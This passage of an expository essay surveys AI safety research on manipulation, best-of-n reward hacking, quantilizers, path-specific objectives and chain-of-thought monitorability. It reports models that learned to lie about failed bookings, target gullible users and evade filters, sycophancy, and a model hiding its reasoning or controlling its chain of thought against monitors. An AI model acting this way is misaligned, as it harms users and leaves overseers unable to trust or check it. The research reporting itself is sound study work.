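- a class of human models that are clearly not conscious, and a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a human, or anything that humans partly affect;
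- perhaps an exception that lets the AI understand its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate them;
- a way to stop it modelling distant civilisations, which might also contain minds;
- some assurance that the AI will keep all these limits when it modifies itself.

The second requirement is demanding because humans affect almost everything an AI is likely to work on. Traffic, prices and the wording on a medicine bottle all reflect what somebody wanted. Arbital gives the example of toaster oven instructions, which make more sense to a reader who considers what their author meant.

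The more modest design uses algorithms that people understand and does not improve itself. Human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may model it, and they never approve the psychology of its programmers. This avoids some of the philosophical questions but takes a lot of labour. If the AI proposed one new human-related subject a second, the monitors would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

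Even a working genie would not satisfy everyone, because the approved class has to suit several purposes. The rule "people buy more when they think stock is running out" is plainly not a person, so it passes a test meant to prevent mind crime, but knowing it helps a manipulator.

### Is the restriction worth its cost?

In a comment on Arbital's page, the researcher Paul Christiano doubted that people would choose to build an AI that avoids modeling them in detail. He thought it would be shocking if they accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. They would need to be very well coordinated, and every reasonable alternative for controlling AI would have to have failed. He also doubted the benefit, because he found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about them. That would be a "super scary bug", and a sign of some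 deeper fault that would probably cause trouble anyway.

The second point answers the worry about manipulation well, but a perfectly obedient AI could still know more about the patient than she wants it to. It could also run simulations that suffer, unless it had some reason not to. A commenter on *Mindcrime* suggested that a sophisticated AI could have such a reason if it preferred not to think in ways people would dislike. Yudkowsky objected that the AI might have to simulate people to find out which simulations they would object to. The commenter thought a rough understanding would be enough to avoid the worst cases, and that the AI could ask about borderline ones or avoid them too, provided the drawbacks weren't too great. They disagreed about how much an AI can learn about human values before its models of humans become dangerous themselves.

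Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that an AI built without human models, as they propose, might be less useful. People find it very hard to write down everything they want from a task, so developers usually let a system learn this from human behaviour or approval. Without a human model, somebody would have to specify each task precisely without mentioning people. That may be possible for proving theorems, but it is harder for designing a transit system, which exists to carry people, and even an abstract puzzle contains hints about its designer. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments for avoiding human models decisive, and mainly wanted more research on an approach that few engineers were trying.

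Shah and Garrabrant partly disagreed about this in their 2021 discussion. Shah preferred to think of human modelling as a matter of degree that depends mostly on the task, so developers could favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing while keeping their usual training methods. He cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an AI that does useful science without modelling anyone. Garrabrant agreed about the task but pointed out that supervision also gives a system information about people. When people judge how a system reasons, and not only its results, their judgements reveal a great deal about them.

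Shah accepted this during the conversation. He guessed, with numbers he admitted were made up, that process-level feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps 1% to a system that works in marketing. Such feedback is the obvious way to teach an AI not to model people, but it would also give the AI more material for modeling them. Training on results alone avoids that problem, but it could produce a system whose reasoning is strange and hard to follow. Garrabrant did not claim to know which danger was greater, and thought researchers should work on both.

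They also agreed that avoiding human models could only be a temporary measure. Shah thought it might make a somewhat superhuman system safer, because a system that knows little about people would struggle to deceive them. But a far more capable system that wanted resources would have a reason to study the people who controlled those resources, and could learn fast. Both doubted that an AI confined to science would solve the larger problem of making AI safe. Garrabrant still wanted to explore the idea because he was pessimistic about the alternatives, but Shah thought training with good human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

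### What language models infer about their users

Developers have since taken almost entirely the opposite approach, training language models on text that people wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant had expected this to produce human models far more readily than training in an artificial world. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. In one test, a user mentions liking the gym and heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia infobox. The researchers traced the answer to individual neurons, some of which respond to words associated with one gender.

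In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal traits from what people write. It is harder to show that a model represents those traits internally while doing something else. Researchers usually look for these representations with a probe, a simple program that learns to predict a trait from the model's activations. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and social class. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified the demographic group of users who had introduced themselves to the model, reaching 100% accuracy within the first half of its layers.

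These scores may be less impressive than they look. If a user's words already give away her gender, a probe can find it in any system that keeps a record of those words. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs predict without the model, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input. Suppose a probe explains 60% of the variation in some trait, simple features of the text explain 55%, and the full text could explain 80%. The probe has recovered (60 − 55)/(80 − 55), or a fifth, of what the model could have added. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a language model has a user model unless there is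 a floor and a ceiling to compare it with.

Changing the representation and observing the effect gives better evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three small language models and 13 user attributes, including gender, education and trust in AI. They showed a model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then compressed the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and added these to the activations of a second copy of the model. The second copy received only the questions, so all its information about the user came from those numbers. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first.

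The researchers could then edit the numbers, for example from values typical of men to values typical of women. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the edited attribute, compared with 21% when they edited the raw activations and 13% when they added random numbers. The edits were not very precise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Outside the questionnaire, edits altered the model's film recommendations and the heroes of its stories, and changing the intent it attributed to the user changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

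Holmov and colleagues also found a reason to doubt results from staged conversations. Probes trained on messages that openly stated the user's traits scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural chats with the same Llama model. Probes trained on natural chats scored about 0.70 on those chats. Their own method selected the 128 numbers during training for how strongly they affect the model's answers. The edits therefore show that such a representation can steer the model, but they are weaker evidence that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

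A model can also represent a trait without using it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied whether prompts used wording associated with men or women, and whether they ended with a man's or a woman's name. Probes could tell the two kinds of wording apart with more than 97% accuracy at best, but could identify the gender of the name only 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Only the wording changed the model's output. A rule against representing gender would forbid both representations, but a rule against acting on it would apply only to the wording.

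None of these user models is nearly detailed enough to be a person, so mind crime gives little reason to object to them. Privacy and manipulation are stronger concerns, because a user rarely knows what the system has inferred about her or how that affects its answers. Some researchers have argued that developers have an ethical duty to show people these inferences and perhaps let people correct them, which might satisfy someone who minds the secrecy more than the modelling. Removing the inferences altogether would be harder to justify. If a model decides whether to refuse partly from what it infers about the user's intentions, removing those inferences might make it worse at distinguishing a nurse who asks about overdoses from someone who is planning one.

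## Can an AI be asked not to look for manipulative options?

An assistant that can tell a patient is anxious doesn't have to use this against her. She may not want the clinic to strip System B of everything it has inferred about her, and could instead ask for a limit on what it does with the information. "Don't manipulate me" could mean any of these:

- B must not send her a manipulative message. This is a behavioural preference, because it concerns only the function *f*.
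- B must not choose a manipulative message. B breaks this rule if it settles on a message that would frighten her and a built-in filter replaces it with the plain reminder. A forbidden choice usually shows up in the output, so the rule is only partly about process.
- B must not look for manipulative messages, either by generating them or by working out how well they would do. B breaks this rule if it tries a frightening message on its model of her, finds that it would work, and sends the plain reminder anyway.

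Only a ban on looking for manipulative options is fully a preference about how an AI thinks, because it distinguishes a system that looked from one that didn't, even if both make the same choice and send the same message. People seem to want something similar from each other, judging by the readers who resented a hospital director for thinking for a long time about money before he saved a child.

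### What counts as manipulation?

There is no agreed definition of manipulation, even when it happens between humans. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four elements. An AI has an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. If the clinic rewards B for attendance, and frightened patients attend, B has an incentive to frighten them. An AI has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This criterion is meant to exclude accidents, and it implies nothing about consciousness. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *Harm*, on one account, means that she would have been better off, on balance, without the AI's action.

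Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its covertness. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator need not cause any false belief. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real plane crashes.

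All four elements (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) are hard to apply. A network with random weights could produce a manipulative sentence by luck, with no incentive behind it. There is no accepted test for intent in an AI, and it is unclear how much a person must fail to understand before the influence counts as covert. Harm depends on contested values. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out, and some would call that a beneficial manipulation.

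A ban on looking for manipulative options also can't rely on a definition of manipulation that requires intent. B has not yet used an unsent draft on anyone, so under that definition none of the drafts would be banned. The rule has to classify drafts by how they would work if B sent them. A draft is manipulative, in this sense, if it would influence the patient in a way she is unaware of and wouldn't agree to, and would leave her worse off in some way. Incentive and intent then help explain why an AI might find and choose such messages.

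Other definitions would lead to different conclusions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. By that definition, B could frighten the patient into a blood test without manipulating her, since the clinic is open about wanting her to come.

The European Union's AI Act is narrower still. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Like the rule against sending manipulative messages, this ban covers the use of manipulation, so it doesn't apply to a system that considers a manipulative message and rejects it.

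The system's thinking could still matter as evidence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the law, connects "purposefully" with intent in the sense above, so a regulator might have to show that the system planned its effect on people. The final text applies whether distortion is the objective or only the effect, so such proof should matter less.

### Why the search matters

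If B never sent a manipulative message, the patient's only complaint about its search would be an intrinsic one. But searching changes what a system is likely to send. Suppose that 1% of the messages B might draft are manipulative, and that these always score higher than honest ones. B writes *n* drafts independently and sends the one with the highest score. An honest message wins only if every draft is honest, which has probability 0.99^*n*, so the chance that B sends a manipulative message is

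1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Drafts | No filter | Filter catches 90% of manipulative drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

*Chance that the message B sends is manipulative, rounded.*

With System B's forty framings, the chance is already one in three. The drafts are no worse than before, but B has more of them to choose from.

The last column shows what happens if the clinic only forbids B from choosing manipulative messages, and enforces this with a filter that removes nine in ten of them before B chooses. The filter works well for ten drafts and poorly for 500. To keep the risk at 1% with 500 drafts, the filter would have to catch 99.8% of manipulative messages. Those that get through are also the ones it is worst at recognising.

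The assumption that manipulative messages always score highest is extreme. If they scored no better than the others, the best of 500 drafts would be manipulative 1% of the time, the same as a single draft. The danger comes from searching widely with a score that favours manipulation, so a remedy could change either the search or the score.

Engineers use this procedure on language models, with a second model to score the answers, and call it best-of-*n* sampling. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the result to an auction, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction as *n* grows or reverses exactly once. In practice it often rises and then falls. A modest search could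 therefore help the patient even when a large one would hurt her. They propose stopping at the turning point, but finding it requires examples whose true quality someone has measured.

Rare bad options also exist in real models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests, most of which got no harmful reply when a model answered once. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times as high, depending on the model. They sampled at random, with no score that favoured harm.

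### When training does the searching

An inspector might find B's forty drafts in a record of its computation. But a similar search can happen earlier, during training, and leave no such record in the finished system.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early demonstration with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones and repeated the cycle, and within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence if the user wanted encouragement.

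In another version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Mixing in safety training had limited success, as did having other language models remove problematic conversations from the training data. The filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation, as one would expect if training favours whatever a filter misses. The background text in these experiments hinted at who was gullible, so real users would be harder to tell apart.

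During training, the developers' program had already compared many replies and adjusted this model's weights, so the model could produce a manipulative reply without first comparing it with an honest one. It could therefore manipulate people without breaking a ban on looking for manipulative options. A patient who wants the ban to protect her would need it to cover training as well, because that is when the program looks for those options.

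Later work on deployed models has mostly studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. People also trusted the sycophantic models more, so training models on user ratings could make the problem worse.

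User feedback is not the only cause of sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 families of open models through 741 saved stages of training. Most families already gave way to users' opinions before the later stages that use human preferences, and those stages sometimes strengthened the tendency and sometimes weakened it. The later stages mostly determined which questions a model would give way on, so two models with the same average score could fail different users.

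### Limiting the search

If wide searches are dangerous, one remedy is to limit their effect. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the single best.

Let *D*(*m*) be the probability that an ordinary source, such as the clinic's nurses, would write message *m*. A quantilizer ranks the messages by score and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*. It discards the rest and draws one of the remaining messages in the original proportions. The kept probabilities add up to *q*, so the system divides each by *q* to make them add up to 1. A kept message now has probability *D*(*m*)/*q*, a discarded one has probability 0, and a message that straddles the cut-off falls in between. For every message, then,

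*Q*(*m*) ≤ *D*(*m*)/*q*.

Adding this up over all the manipulative messages gives the same bound for the group. If nurses write a manipulative message 1% of the time and *q* is one tenth, the quantilizer sends one at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the time. The rate reaches 10% when all the manipulative messages are in the top tenth, as in the example above. The same reasoning applies to expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives Taylor's result that choosing from the top tenth causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as copying the ordinary source.

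The best of ten drafts carried almost the same risk, but a quantilizer can rank far more drafts without increasing that risk. Out of 500 drafts, about five would be manipulative, and the quantilizer would choose at random among the top 50.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Manipulation has to be rare in the ordinary source. If nurses manipulated patients 5% of the time, the bound would be 50%.
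- It covers a single choice. A patient who gets ten messages, each with a 10% risk, has a 65% chance of at least one manipulative message if the risks are independent.
- The bound on average cost treats the harm that the score leaves out as a cost that can't fall below zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if the score can understate how good an option is by an unlimited amount, the guarantee fails.
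- The system has to follow *Q*, which a trained network will only approximate.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scoring. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system that maximised its points leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation of human players in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a co-author of a related proposal said that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

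Even a perfect quantilizer would not fully give the patient what she asked for, because it still scores manipulative drafts along with all the others. It only limits how much a draft's score can raise its chance of being chosen.

### Changing what the search rewards

The other remedy is to stop manipulative messages from scoring better. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call some parts of the world delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do damage by influencing them deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method removes the AI's incentive to influence those beliefs at all, rather than telling it which ones to promote.

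The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing in it, and the robot can push him into the river without losing points. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes him in. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the man will stay where he is whatever it does. Pushing him therefore gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, it will take the short way.

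Let *Z* be the delicate part of the world and *Z*(*a*) its state after action *a*. An ordinary system chooses *a* to maximise *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)). A path-specific system maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)), where *ā* is some default action. If the clinic treated the patient's fear as delicate, B would estimate her chance of attending after each message as if she were only as frightened as a standard reminder would make her. A frightening message would get no credit for frightening her. If that was its only advantage, it would no longer outscore honest messages, and B could write 500 drafts with about the same 1% risk as writing one.

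This approach has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what counts as delicate, and an AI that gets no credit for raising attendance through fear may still get credit for raising it through guilt. B also needs to predict how attendance depends on fear, which requires the kind of human model that some people would rather it didn't have. When actions have effects over several steps, experiments alone can't measure the quantity B is supposed to maximise, so its designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

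Farquhar and colleagues emphasise another condition, stability, which means that the delicate part must withstand effects that nobody is aiming for. They tested their method on a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

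Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to designs in which an AI searches for the plan that an evaluator will rate highest, because such an AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, even if its designers never wanted that. He would rather change the AI's goal so that it values what the ratings were supposed to measure. According to *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, an AI's values help determine which plans it considers next, so a system that can reflect on its own thinking will steer away from plans that would fool it.

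If B valued the patient's understanding of her options, it would have no motive to look for tricks, just as an honest nurse has none. That comes closest to what she asked for. But it is difficult to give a system the right value. Training that rewards attendance might make B want patients to turn up, and a capable search for ways to achieve that could lead it back to frightening them. Turner thinks that an AI's values don't have to withstand every possible trick, since the AI isn't searching for ways to exploit them. That is plausible for a value that is slightly incomplete, but much less so for one aimed at the wrong thing.

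### Options that a good person doesn't consider

Philosophers have argued about whether a good person resists certain options or never considers them. Bernard Williams, in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, Williams thinks he has had "one thought too many".

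Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), describes "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A father who promises to base decisions about his son's schooling only on what is good for the boy has a reason to set aside any disadvantage to himself. John McDowell, writing in the late 1970s, held that for a virtuous person some considerations are "silenced". When courage requires her to act, the danger gives her no reason at all to hold back, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

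These ideas are easiest to tell apart when an AI has to think about manipulation to do its job. Suppose a fraudster is texting patients that they will lose their appointments unless they pay a fee tonight, and the clinic asks B to warn them. To write a useful warning, B has to work out that the text is effective because the deadline leaves no time to check and the sender's name looks official. B may even need to write an example of such a text.

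Bernard Williams's objection doesn't apply here, since he was concerned with the thoughts that lead someone to act, and B isn't considering whether it should itself defraud the patient. But he was describing a good husband and gave no procedure for telling those thoughts from others, which an engineer would need. Raz's exclusionary reasons rule out acting on a consideration, not thinking about it, so his idea easily allows B's thinking here but supports only a ban on choosing manipulative options. B could test forty frightening messages on its model of the patient as long as it gave their effectiveness no weight in its choice, and a patient who dislikes the testing would still object.

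McDowell's idea fits best. Deadlines make people act without checking, which is a good reason to warn the patient about them but no reason to invent one for her. A system that worked this way could have all the fraudster's knowledge without any inclination to use his methods. The idea also suggests a better wording for the request: B may think about manipulation as a subject, but must not generate or evaluate manipulative messages as options for itself.

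### Can an AI avoid what it has to recognise?

An AI must be able to recognise manipulative messages to avoid them, which requires knowing what manipulates people. A ban on looking for manipulative options might therefore seem self-defeating.

But knowing what works is different from searching for it. B could write a reminder from the medical facts, check it for known tricks, and start again if it found one. If B sent the first draft to pass, a check that catches 90% of manipulative drafts would reduce the risk of sending one from 1% to about 0.1%, however many attempts it took. If B wrote 500 drafts and sent the highest-scoring one to pass the same check, the risk would be 39%. The ban can therefore allow B to check a draft for faults, as long as it doesn't rank drafts by their effect on the patient. B would have to start fresh each time, because if it revised drafts in response to rejections,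 it could gradually learn what the check misses.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, raises a harder problem in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). If deceiving people would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and being good at solving problems includes being good at exploiting useful facts. An AI trained to avoid thoughts that look deceptive may still arrive at a deceptive plan through steps that all look harmless, as it gets better at combining ordinary ways of thinking, such as restating a problem in simpler terms. Developers can't forbid those steps, because the AI needs them for other tasks. *thoughts on solving deep deception 1*, a reply to Soares, points out that an agent can mislead someone without thinking about how to deceive.

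The clinic's assistant could do this with simple methods. Suppose B has no concept of fear and only compares attendance after messages with different wordings, lengths and sending times. It might find that short messages sent late at night and containing the word "results" bring in the most patients. B would then have learned to frighten people, even though nobody reading its reasoning would find a thought about doing so.

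Soares thinks the problem could be solved in two ways. Developers could understand an AI's thinking well enough to ensure that its thoughts never combine in this way, but he believes this would take far more mastery than most people expect. He also considers early success with simple AIs weak evidence that the training will hold in more capable ones. Alternatively, developers could ensure that deception doesn't help, so that an AI could freely consider it and correctly conclude that it wouldn't be useful.

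A path-specific objective is an attempt at the second, but it covers only what its designers thought to call delicate. The clinic could also use a cruder method and score B on whether patients can explain afterwards what the test is for and why they agreed to it. A late-night message about "results" would probably score badly, whether or not B understood why it worked. Some other manipulative message might still score well, and a wide enough search would tend to find it.

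## What does it mean for an AI to reason legibly, and do current models do it?

The clinic can forbid System B to rank its drafts by their effect on the patient, but the rule is little use unless somebody can tell whether B follows it. The easiest way would be to read B's chain of thought. The patient may also want readable reasoning for its own sake, as in her objection to System C. People call such reasoning legible, but the word covers several properties that can come apart:

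- Reasoning is readable if a person can understand what the text means.
- It is faithful if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
- It is complete enough if it includes whatever matters to the reader, such as a prediction that a message will frighten the patient.
- It is checkable if someone less able than the reasoner can tell whether it is sound.

Text can be readable without being faithful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a test in which Astra had to name the official nicknamed "masked man on the white horse" but was told to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and Astra then gave the right answer.

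Faithful reasoning can also leave out the important part. Suppose B writes that the patient has missed two appointments and that short messages work best, so it will send a short one tonight. Both considerations affected its choice. But if B also predicted that a late message would alarm her, and chose the timing for that reason, the text omits what she would most like to know.

Finally, B might set out every step of a 300-page argument for changing her medicine. A nurse could understand each sentence, and the argument could be exactly the one B used, but the nurse might be unable to tell whether an estimate on page 212 is right. An argument can also be checkable without revealing the process behind it. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

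Even if the important information is in the text, the reader may be unable to extract it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, analyse this problem using mutual information. If *Y* is the kind of message B sends and *Z* is its chain of thought, their mutual information is

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*).

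*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the message beforehand, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is what remains after an ideal reader has read the chain of thought. Suppose half of B's messages are frightening, and B writes the word "heron" in its reasoning before those messages and no others. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the text contains everything an observer would need. But a nurse who doesn't know what the word signals learns nothing from it. Anwar and colleagues show that monitoring requires some mutual information between the reasoning and the output, but that this isn't sufficient. They use the term "information gap" for the shortfall in what the monitor can extract.

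### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train models to give checkable answers. They used school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a written solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when playing a helpful prover, and of wrong ones when playing a sneaky prover. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

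The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though their judgements weren't used to train it. However, they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training for correctness alone made solutions more accurate but harder for people to check.

Models have since advanced far beyond school maths, but the experiment still shows that making answers correct and making them checkable are different goals. The method needs problems with known answers, which are scarce where people most need help checking. It also rewards the written solution regardless of the computation that produced it. If a patient asked B how it had reached its decision, B might therefore give an excellent argument for the decision rather than an account of how it was made.

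A reader can sometimes spot a bad intention without being able to check the work. According to *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, a weaker model can monitor a stronger one by reading its chain of thought. A sentence about cheating on a test is easy to understand even if the code that cheats is not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this as monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

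### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

A chain of thought is better evidence of a model's computation if the model needs it to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that current language models, because of their design, have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can carry out before it produces its next word.

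Imagine a large set of numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. The model starts at box 7 and has to say which box it reaches after 1,000 moves. It can't open the boxes all at once, because it doesn't know which one comes tenth until it has opened the ninth. Suppose that each layer can open one box and the network has 100 layers. After 100 moves it has run out of layers, so it writes down the number it has reached, and that number enters the first layer as part of the next input. The whole task takes ten passes through the network, with nine written notes along the way. In general, a task of *s* successive steps on a network that can do *d* steps per pass needs at least

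⌈*s*/*d*⌉ − 1

notes, where the brackets mean rounding up. The network can reuse activations from earlier words, but only by passing them upwards to higher layers, which doesn't make the chain any longer. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as text.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) developed this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They distinguished between tasks that a model can't do without writing its reasoning down and tasks where it only tends to write it down. The first kind gives more assurance, because a tendency could disappear with further training. They recommended reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods, since some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. They also warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might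 be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

The argument applies only to long reasoning. B might need a page of working to schedule a thousand appointments, but it could choose the alarming message in a few steps that it never writes down. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts this limit in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He describes the chain of thought as a way to monitor the extra ability that a model gains by reasoning in words. The chain of thought won't necessarily reveal bad tendencies that don't depend on that reasoning.

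Anything that lets a network do more before it writes each word also weakens the argument. Developers could add layers or use the same layers several times, and a better-trained network could learn shortcuts. If it had learned where ten moves lead from any box, it could make all 1,000 moves in 100 layers without writing anything.

The notes a model writes as it reasons might also stop making sense to people. The threats Korbak lists include a drift away from readable English, training that directly or indirectly shapes the text, and a shift to reasoning in activations instead of text.

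### How much can models do without writing it down?

To measure unwritten reasoning, researchers make a model answer immediately and find the problems it gets right half the time. The time a person typically needs for those problems is the model's time horizon without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated from 43 benchmarks that this horizon was roughly three minutes for models like GPT-5.5 and had doubled about once a year since 2019.

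AISI tested Astra on competition maths, and OpenAI reports a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling a year, that increase would take about three years. AISI cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a broader set of tasks, and the results make it less likely that leaked maths problems explain the whole jump. Astra did so well that the tasks could barely measure its time horizon, but the researchers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks with many sequential steps, such as following a chain of lookups like the one through the boxes.

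In AISI's December 2026 review, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that, without written working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain, but all these estimates put Astra far ahead of earlier models.

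Better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, seems to be part of the cause. Researchers measure success at this stage by perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity and some changes to a network's architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this kind of reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

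Learned shortcuts would explain the correlation, but the correlation alone doesn't show that they cause it. If the correlation persists, models will become harder to monitor simply because developers get better at training them to predict text.

### Can models control what their reasoning shows?

A model that can easily change how its reasoning looks could hide something in it, so researchers also measure this ability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

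The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten.

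OpenAI called this good news but said it didn't understand why control was so low or whether it would stay low. But six months later, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time when its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, though control still fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

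OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. In March, it had found the opposite for reinforcement learning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Korbak as saying that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with previous models. The effect evidently depends on the model or on what the training rewards, but it isn't yet clear which.

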